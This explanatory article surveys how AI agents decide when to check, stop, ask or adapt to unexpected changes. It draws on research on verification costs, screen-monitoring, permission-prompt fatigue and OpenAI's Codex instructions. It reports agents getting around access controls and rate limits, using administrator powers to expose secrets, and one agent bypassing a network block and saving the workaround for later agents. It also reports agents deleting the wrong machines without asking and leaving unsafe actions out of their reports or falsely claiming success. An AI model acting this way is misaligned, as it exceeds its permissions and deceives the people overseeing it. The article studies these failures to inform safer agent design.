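A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. This condition adds something to the simple rule, which assumes that the agent will act after a good result and stop after a bad one. Suppose that a remembered fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, that declining to act costs $10, and that a $1 check gives the right answer 90% of the time. With these illustrative numbers, Wang and colleagues' formulas give three ranges:

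- If a mistake would cost less than about $31, the agent should proceed without checking.
- If it would cost between $31 and $720, the agent should check.
- If it would cost more than $720, the agent should decline without checking.

In the last range, the agent shouldn't pay for the check, because it would decline to act whatever the result. Even after a reassuring result, there is a 1.2% chance that the fact is wrong. With a possible loss of $1,000, the expected loss from acting is about $12, more than the $10 cost of declining. The agent should decline unless it can get a more reliable check.

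Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. In ToolSandbox, an agent learned facts in one session, the researchers secretly altered some of them, and the agent then proposed an action from memory. Some alterations were irrelevant to the action, and some available checks were unreliable or contradicted each other. The test used 640 cases, each repeated three times. The "fixed selection" in the table used the same estimates as AMV-Guard but chose all its checks in advance.

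| Method | ToolSandbox: harmful actions | ToolSandbox: cost of checks | AppWorld: harmful actions | AppWorld: cost of checks | AppWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Fixed selection | 0% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the fixed selection, and both stopped every harmful action without blocking a safe one. The always-check method still let many harmful actions through because it didn't account for how unreliable the checks were. In AppWorld, the always-check method was slightly safer than AMV-Guard but blocked nearly half of the safe actions and completed far fewer tasks. AMV-Guard spent 21% less on checks than the fixed selection in AppWorld but completed slightly fewer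 tasks, though with only 100 tasks that difference could easily be chance.

The researchers made harmful actions common on purpose, so the results don't show how much an ordinary user would benefit from checking. ToolSandbox's task scores are also a poor guide to safety. The agent that never checked completed 68% of its tasks and caused harm in 69% of its runs, so many runs must have counted as both successful and harmful.

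A separate test varied the assumed loss while holding the action and memories fixed. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let harmful actions through in 64.2% of the medium cases and none of the high ones. A harness that minimizes expected loss will accept some harm when the loss assigned to it is low, so somebody has to set the losses carefully. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing them.

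The estimates of p matter just as much, because an overconfident agent will conclude that it doesn't need to check even if it follows the cost rule correctly. When AMV-Guard used the raw confidence attached to its information instead of estimates adjusted against past errors, it never ran a check and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases.

### When to look at a moving screen

Most harnesses for agents that work from screenshots wait a fixed time after each action before taking the next screenshot. Su and colleagues found waits of 0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts for a single desktop benchmark. No fixed wait suits every action, because half of the screens settled within 1.22 seconds but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds.

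Su and colleagues measure the cost of poor timing as wasted time. For each step,

wasted time = idle time + c × (premature observation + stale action).

Idle time is how long the agent keeps waiting after the screen is ready. The other two terms equal 1 if the agent looked too early or acted on an outdated screen, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The constant c is the time lost to such a mistake. In the experiments, that time was measured from logs instead of choosing a value for c.

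NightWatch uses a small model to check the screen ten times a second while the main model works. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of the next click is still there. The harness can then use the answers to interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel a pending action or end a wait early. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have hit an orange square, and the agent chose again from a new screenshot.

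The table compares NightWatch with fixed waits and with Xu's pixel comparison before each click, all using the same large model as the agent.

| | Fixed waits | Pixel comparison | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop: share of time wasted | 16.3% | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| Desktop: tasks completed | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Changing web pages: tasks completed | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| Live dashboards only: tasks completed | 70.4% | 51.9% | 81.5% |

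NightWatch roughly halved the wasted time on the desktop, but the total time per task fell by only 8% because the main model's reasoning takes up most of that total. The gain on web pages that change is less certain, because success rates varied by four or five percentage points between runs and NightWatch did no better than fixed waits when the agent was a smaller model.

On the changing pages, the pixel comparison did worse than no check at all. Su and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it cannot tell a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click. Each false alarm makes the agent decide again while the page keeps changing. Irrelevant changes appear to be common in their desktop logs. With fixed waits, something on the screen changed noticeably before 17.4% of actions, but the area around the target changed before only 1.2% of clicks and other targeted actions. Some changes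 outside that area may have mattered, such as a new price, but a monitor that stopped the agent for all of them would interrupt it often.

NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed every time, with or without NightWatch.

### What false alarms do to people

If a check warns the user instead of sending the agent back, each false alarm also affects how the user treats the next warning. With the illustrative numbers above, 100,000 purchases would produce about 475 correct warnings and 1,990 false ones, so about one warning in five would be correct. With a 20% false-alarm rate, about one in 43 would be correct.

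Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline during a session is a reason to be wary of relying on prompts.

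Such inattention raises the break-even loss in the cost rule. With everything else unchanged, if a user acts on only 17% of correct warnings, the break-even loss in the earlier example rises from $4.20 to about $25. At 5%, it rises to $84.

Reminders to clinicians show a similar pattern. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders about recommended care. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting one. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over the following months, so the problem seems to be the number of reminders and their repetition more than familiarity alone.

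People also switch warnings off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. A harness therefore shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof that a check is unnecessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

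The best evidence that false alarms cause people to disable a warning comes from smoke alarms. Cooking sets off ionization alarms more often than photoelectric ones. The *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008) randomly assigned one type or the other to 761 households. After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones, most often because the battery was disconnected or missing. In *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, the ionization alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and residents had disconnected 19% of them, compared with 4% of the photoelectric ones.

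People may disable an alarm that often goes off falsely, even if it has proven useful. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* (Pharoah, Zweig and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,200 alarms in a Cape Town settlement for a year. The alarms warned of 11 real fires or cooking accidents, but false alarms became more frequent and many households took the devices down. Users would probably also turn off a monitor that stopped an agent every time an advertisement or clock changed, even if it prevented many wrong clicks.

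A developer can reduce the number of false alarms or make each one less disruptive. Claude Code's automatic classifier does both, although it looks for dangerous actions rather than environmental changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reviews those blocks and reduces the rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually results in one retry. Claude Code interrupts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

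The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real examples. If 0.5% of actions were dangerous and each false alarm cost 50 cents, the second stage would be worth using only when a missed dangerous action cost less than about $78. Above that, the extra false alarms would cost less than the extra misses.

### Checking before irreversible actions

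*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking every action in advance. If a check wrongly refuses an action, the agent knows and can try again, but when a wrong action goes through without an error, nothing prompts the agent to repair it, and some effects can't be repaired. It is therefore better to accept some needless refusals.

For costly irreversible actions, the cost rule leads to the same policy. With the earlier figures, checking before a $10,000 transfer is worthwhile if the chance of a relevant change is more than about one in 475,000, so the harness hardly needs to estimate that chance. A fixed requirement to check is also easier to audit than a calculation that depends on the model's confidence, and it protects against badly wrong estimates.

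The argument is weaker for actions that are irreversible but trivial, such as sending a thank-you message. It also depends on the agent being able to recover from a refusal, but a login code may expire or the last ticket may sell while the agent tries again. The always-check method's poor results in AppWorld show how much work needless refusals can prevent.

One more automatic check may not be enough when the stakes are highest, as Wang and colleagues' $720 threshold illustrates. They say AMV-Guard doesn't replace human approval of irreversible actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People can consider such decisions carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A user is more likely to consider a request to confirm a $10,000 transfer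 carefully if they haven't already dismissed 50 warnings about harmless changes.

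## What should an agent do when it finds an unexpected change?

An agent that finds an unexpected change can carry on, revise its plan, ask the user or stop. Developers disagree about which should be the default. OpenAI appears to have moved its coding agent from stopping at every unexpected change towards working around most of them. The best response depends on whether the change matters to the task, who could have made it, and whether the agent can undo its next action.

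### Five responses

Take the plane ticket with the $600 limit again, but suppose that the fare has risen from $500 to only $550 when the agent comes to pay. The agent has five options:

- It can carry on, buying the ticket without mentioning the increase.
- It can buy the ticket and tell the user that the fare went up.
- It can replan, for example by looking for another flight at about $500.
- It can ask whether $550 is acceptable and hold the purchase until the user answers.
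- It can stop, leaving the ticket unbought and the rest of the trip unplanned.

Telling the user after the purchase helps only if the ticket is refundable or the user can learn something for next time. Asking first avoids that problem, but somebody has to be there to answer. If the user is asleep, the purchase waits until morning, when the fare may be higher still. While it waits, the agent can continue with other work, such as searching for a hotel, which is the main advantage of asking over stopping.

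In this example, the agent should probably buy the ticket and mention the price increase, since $550 is within the user's limit. The choice is harder when the instructions don't cover the change.

### The case for stopping to ask

An agent usually can't tell why something changed. Suppose it is about to run a script and finds a new line that sends a copy of the results to an unfamiliar server. A colleague setting up a backup could have added that line, and so could an attacker stealing data. The version history may name the person who added it, but an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account will appear under the colleague's name. The user can often settle the question in seconds by remembering the edit or asking the colleague.

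Agents also explain unexpected changes badly. The phone agent, for example, mistook Qian and colleagues' attack for a failed launch. An agent that accepts any plausible new state is easy to exploit, because an attacker only has to create a state that looks plausible.

This argument depends on the user knowing more than the agent. The user often does when a colleague made the change, but a user who receives a vague warning about an unfamiliar file may know less than the agent and approve the action just to get the work finished.

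### The case for adapting

Most changes are harmless, and few of the changes recorded in Su and colleagues' desktop logs were near the agent's target. If an agent working overnight halts because a program reformats a file at 11 p.m., its user gains nothing. People also learn to approve requests without reading them when an agent asks too often.

Stopping can itself do harm. An agent moving a medical appointment may cancel the old one and then find that somebody has taken the new slot. If it stops there, the patient has no appointment. A coding agent that stops halfway through renaming a function leaves a program that doesn't run. In both cases, the agent should at least restore a working state before it waits for an answer.

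A rule to stop at any change also lets anyone who can cause a change stop the agent. Anyone who can edit a shared document could halt every agent that uses it by adding a space, without deceiving any of them.

The two views agree on the extreme cases. Under both, an agent should keep working when a clock advances, and ask before sending money to a new account. They differ on changes that affect the task and have no known author. Adapting to such a change is safe only if the agent can work out what the change means and stay within its own limits while working around it.

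### How OpenAI revised its instructions to Codex

OpenAI has taken each view at different times in its instructions for Codex. In the prompt for GPT-5-Codex, it told the model to "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed" if it noticed unexpected changes it hadn't made. This rule appears in a mirrored copy of OpenAI's repository, in *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested*, a change that added another restriction beside it.

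Taken literally, the rule would make the agent stop if a colleague fixed a typo in an unrelated file. Milder instructions in the same prompt covered any uncommitted changes in the project. The model was never to revert them, and was to work with those in files it had recently touched and ignore those in unrelated files. The prompt didn't explain how these instructions fitted with the order to stop.

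Two later versions of the rule appear in *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous, undated page on the text-comparison site Diffchecker. If the copies are accurate, OpenAI relaxed the rule twice. The table applies each version to a simple task in which the user asks the agent to raise a program's timeout from 30 to 60 seconds.

| Wording | A colleague edits an unrelated file | A colleague sets the same timeout to 10 seconds | A colleague deletes the feature that uses the timeout |
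|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at any unexpected change | Stop and ask | Stop and ask | Stop and ask |
| Stop only if the change directly conflicts with the task | Carry on | Stop and ask | Stop and ask |
| Ask only if the change makes the task impossible | Carry on | Unclear | Ask |

The middle case is unclear under OpenAI's newest wording, which tells the model to work with changes that affect its task and not to undo them. The agent can't keep the colleague's 10 seconds and also set the user's 60. It could decide that this makes the task impossible and that it should ask. It could also decide to write 60, since nothing prevents it from doing so, but it would then overwrite the colleague's decision without asking anyone.

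OpenAI didn't explain the revision in either of the later prompts. Part of the reason may be that it had trained its models not to revert users' edits, which would make an emergency stop less necessary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stop rule was still in the prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had already received this training. OpenAI may also have found that the agent stopped too often.

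Under the newest wording, the model should also assume that unfamiliar changes came from the user or from generated output. This assumption is sensible in most projects and discourages the agent from "repairing" a user's work. But it identifies the source of a change before the agent has investigated, and it leaves out attackers. The rule also doesn't require the agent to mention a change it has worked around, although a separate line calls for a clear account of the outcome.

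OpenAI kept a firmer rule for actions that are hard to undo. In both later versions, the model needs the user's request or approval before it uses a destructive command, such as one that resets the whole project. Under the revision, the agent therefore pauses before it destroys something rather than when it finds a change.

OpenAI ships Codex with separate instructions for particular models, so users of the same tool may get different rules. In a copy from a later release, published by Tech Dev Notes, an older model's prompt still has the original stop rule. A developer who switches models could therefore find that the agent no longer stops for edits that used to halt it.

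Developers can also write stricter instructions for their own projects. Daniel Vaughan (2026) suggests telling Codex to reread every file before changing it, and to stop and show the user the difference if the content no longer matches the last reading. Vaughan also gives a script that compares hashes and, if a file has changed, blocks the edit and tells the agent to reread the file. Because the script doesn't stop the task, a developer who uses both has to decide which response takes priority.

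### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, describes two ways an agent can cause harm by accident (OpenAI, 2025). It can pursue the wrong goal, for example by deleting a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop", or it can understand the task but make a mistake carrying it out. To reduce the first risk, OpenAI wanted the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask about those where appropriate. To reduce the second, it wanted the model to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

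An unexpected change can cause either kind of mistake. If a folder that the user called "old drafts" now contains this week's work, the instruction to delete it no longer reflects what the user wants. If the folder has only moved, the goal is still clear, and the agent needs to find the new location.

OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 post on its approach to the Model Spec that, to balance asking and adapting, an agent should fill in gaps in its instructions itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This favours adapting for small decisions and caution for actions that reach beyond the task.

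The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more openly on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to act well in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that a new part on human oversight asks models to make errors and risks visible.

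These principles give clearer support for reporting a change than for stopping work. An agent that works around a changed permission without telling the user has hidden something the user may need to know, even if the finished work is correct. But the principles set no threshold for how large a change must be before the agent should wait for an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

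The harness can require the agent to pause even when the model would have continued. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an approval policy that controls when the agent must ask before acting, and a sandbox that usually limits the agent to the current project. The policy can require approval for tool calls that have side effects or are labeled destructive. This protects against some bad decisions, but it doesn't tell the user what has changed unless the approval prompt includes that information.

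### What agents do after a surprise

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an ordinary error, rather than an attack, blocks their task. The researchers gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or downloading a dataset, and simulated a missing file, a missing web page, a refused permission or a limit on the number of downloads. They then looked for unsafe behaviour, such as searching private files, getting around access controls or contacting strangers.

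At least one such behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 65%. The same grading of 406 successful runs without errors found only one of medium severity and none of high severity. The errors therefore seem to have prompted the behaviour, and the grader wasn't simply flagging normal work.

In one run, a website limited how often the agent could download a file. The agent looked for ways around the limit, found the site owner's contact details in a résumé, and used a simulated email tool to send the owner an unsolicited request for the data. In another run, the agent lacked permission to read a local file. It found that it had administrator powers and used them to print the computer's stored settings, which exposed the protected value along with unrelated secrets.

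The number of unsafe behaviours depended heavily on the kind of obstacle. The researchers ran 144 trials with GPT-5, half with a missing file and half with a script that needed a missing software package. They counted 132 unsafe behaviours in the missing-file trials and six in the missing-package trials. A likely reason is that installing a package is an ordinary repair, while the agent has no way to produce a file that doesn't exist. Agents may therefore adapt fairly safely when the task has a legitimate way forward, but behave unsafely when it has none and they keep looking for one.

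Telling a model to think for longer didn't make it safer. The researchers also considered stopping unusually long runs, since unsafe runs tended to take more steps, but this prevented many agents from completing their tasks.

The 65% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because more than half of the GPT-5 runs with an error used the same scenario, a missing web page, and several of the agents had full access to the computer. A language model did most of the grading. Its labels for the type of behaviour closely matched those of human experts, but a second model's labels matched its own only 82% of the time on whether a run contained any unsafe behaviour. The obstacles also produced visible errors or missing information, so the results show how agents act once they know something is wrong but don't test whether they would notice a silent change.

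A rule to stop protects the user only if the harness lets the agent stop. In one small trial with Claude Code, the agent discovered a block on its network access, sensibly stopped and recorded what it had found. But it was running in a mode that makes it persist until it reaches a goal, so the harness prompted it to continue. It then got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in its memory, where later agents could find them.

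Reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting files in July 2026 give weaker evidence about unexpected changes. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* collects accounts from developers who lost files or databases while Sol had unrestricted access to their machines. In one, a cleanup command pointed at the wrong location and wiped a home directory. Sol made that mistake while carrying out the task, not in response to a change. An incident that Vaughan attributes to OpenAI's testing is more relevant. Sol was supposed to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, but deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking.

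These accounts are second-hand, and Vaughan's post also blames Sol for a deletion in April 2026, before the June preview it describes. They are still a reason to keep an agent away from data the user must not lose. According to Vaughan, all the reported July deletions happened without the sandbox that normally confines Codex to the project folder.

### Three changes, three responses

The three questions about relevance, authorship and reversibility lead to different answers for a shifted page, a shared file and a payment.

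| | Page layout shifts | A person edits the same file | A payee's bank details change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter to the task? | Only to where the agent clicks | If the agent changes or relies on the edited part | Yes, it determines who gets the money |
| Who could have made it? | The website or an advertiser | Usually the user, a colleague or a formatting tool | The supplier, an employee or a fraudster |
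| Can the agent undo its action? | Often, but not after a purchase | Usually, if a copy of the edit exists | Rarely |
| What should it do? | Find the target again and carry on | Work with the edit and mention it, or ask if the two conflict | Hold the payment and ask |

When an advertisement pushes a button down the page, the agent should look again, confirm that the item and price are the same, and click the button in its new position. It doesn't need to know what moved the button, because the action and the reason for it are unchanged. It also doesn't need to tell the user, who would learn nothing useful.

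This answer covers only layout changes. If the new element is a payment or permission dialog, the agent should treat it as a new decision. If the page moves every time the agent tries to click, the agent should give up after a few attempts and tell the user, since it has no good reason to expect the next attempt to work.

Changes to a shared file require more interpretation. Suppose again that the user wants a timeout of 60 seconds, and that a colleague has changed the program to count in milliseconds. The agent should write 60,000, run the tests and mention the change of units in its final message. If the colleague has instead set the timeout to 10 seconds, the user and the colleague want different values. The agent should then leave the file alone, ask which value to use, and continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

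The agent should protect the colleague's edit before doing anything else. Version control can undo the agent's mistakes, but it may have no copy of an edit the colleague saved a minute ago and hasn't committed, so if the agent overwrites that edit, asking about it later won't bring it back.

Agents also have trouble adapting to another person's code. In the *SWE-Touch* tests, some agents left a conflicting edit in place, while others challenged it but wrote a replacement that was wrong, incomplete or poorly tested. Agents often made more tool calls without recovering. Daniel Vaughan (2026) points out that the agents received messages about these edits, so noticing them wasn't the main obstacle. An agent that works with a colleague's change should therefore test the parts of the program that the change affects, even if the agent's own edit looks trivial.

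Suppose a user approves an $8,000 payment to a supplier on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent finds a different account number in the supplier's record. The supplier may have changed banks, an employee may have corrected a typing error, or a fraudster may have gained access to the record. The agent must stop the payment, because the user approved it for the old account and the agent has no authority to pay the new one.

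Rereading the record won't help, because the record itself has changed. In the clinic and insurance tests, the current value was always correct. Here the newest value may be fraudulent, and if so, an agent that has learned to trust the latest information would send the money to the wrong person. Paying the old account isn't safe either, because the supplier may have closed it.

The agent should hold this payment, carry on with the others, and ask the user to confirm the account with the supplier. The user should call a number that was on file before the change, because a fraudster who altered the account number may have altered the phone number too. If a day's delay costs $40 and a fraudulent payment would lose the full $8,000, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.5%. The harness can enforce the pause by tying the approval to both the supplier's name and the account number.

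The loss would be lower for a small payment to a friend, but asking the user still takes little time. Independent confirmation, such as a bank's check that the new account belongs to the supplier, would be a stronger reason to adapt. Even then, the user should see the new details before the agent pays.

### What to tell the user

"The supplier record has changed. Do you want to continue?" is a poor report, because the user can't tell what changed or what "continue" would do. A more useful message about the payment might read:

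> I have not paid Harlow Printing's $8,000 invoice. On Monday you approved payment to the account ending 4471. The supplier record now shows an account ending 9026, entered on Tuesday at 16:12. I don't know who changed it or why. Could you call Harlow on the number you had before Tuesday to confirm the account? I have paid the other six invoices.

The user can act on this without repeating the agent's investigation. It gives the old and new values side by side, separates what the agent knows from what it doesn't, and identifies which payments have gone out. It also leaves out any guess that the supplier has changed banks, which might reassure the user without evidence.

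If the agent has already worked around a change, it can give less detail and usually doesn't need to interrupt the user. For the timeout, one sentence in the final message is enough to say that the program now counts in milliseconds, so the agent set the value to 60,000. If the agent did something the user might want to reverse, the message should also explain how to reverse it.

When the agent can't continue, it should say so and offer a way forward. In *Background agents cannot update a PR if the PR was manually updated*, a Cursor user describes manually editing code changes that an agent had proposed. The agent then stopped saving its work, but its page implied that the update had gone through, so the user had to check the code to discover the failure. The user found that Codex had the same limitation but explained it and suggested starting a new set of changes.

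We can't yet rely on agents to report everything they do. In Jha and colleagues' tests, the final reports omitted 41% of the unsafe behaviours that agents successfully carried out. One agent downloaded an ordinary web page in place of a missing dataset, analysed it as if it were the data, and reported success. Another admitted getting around a network block but didn't mention the instructions it had saved for later agents.

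The harness already has the earlier observation, the current one and a log of every tool call, so it can attach the changed values and completed actions to the agent's message. The model still has to explain why the change matters, but the user can check that explanation against a record the model didn't write.
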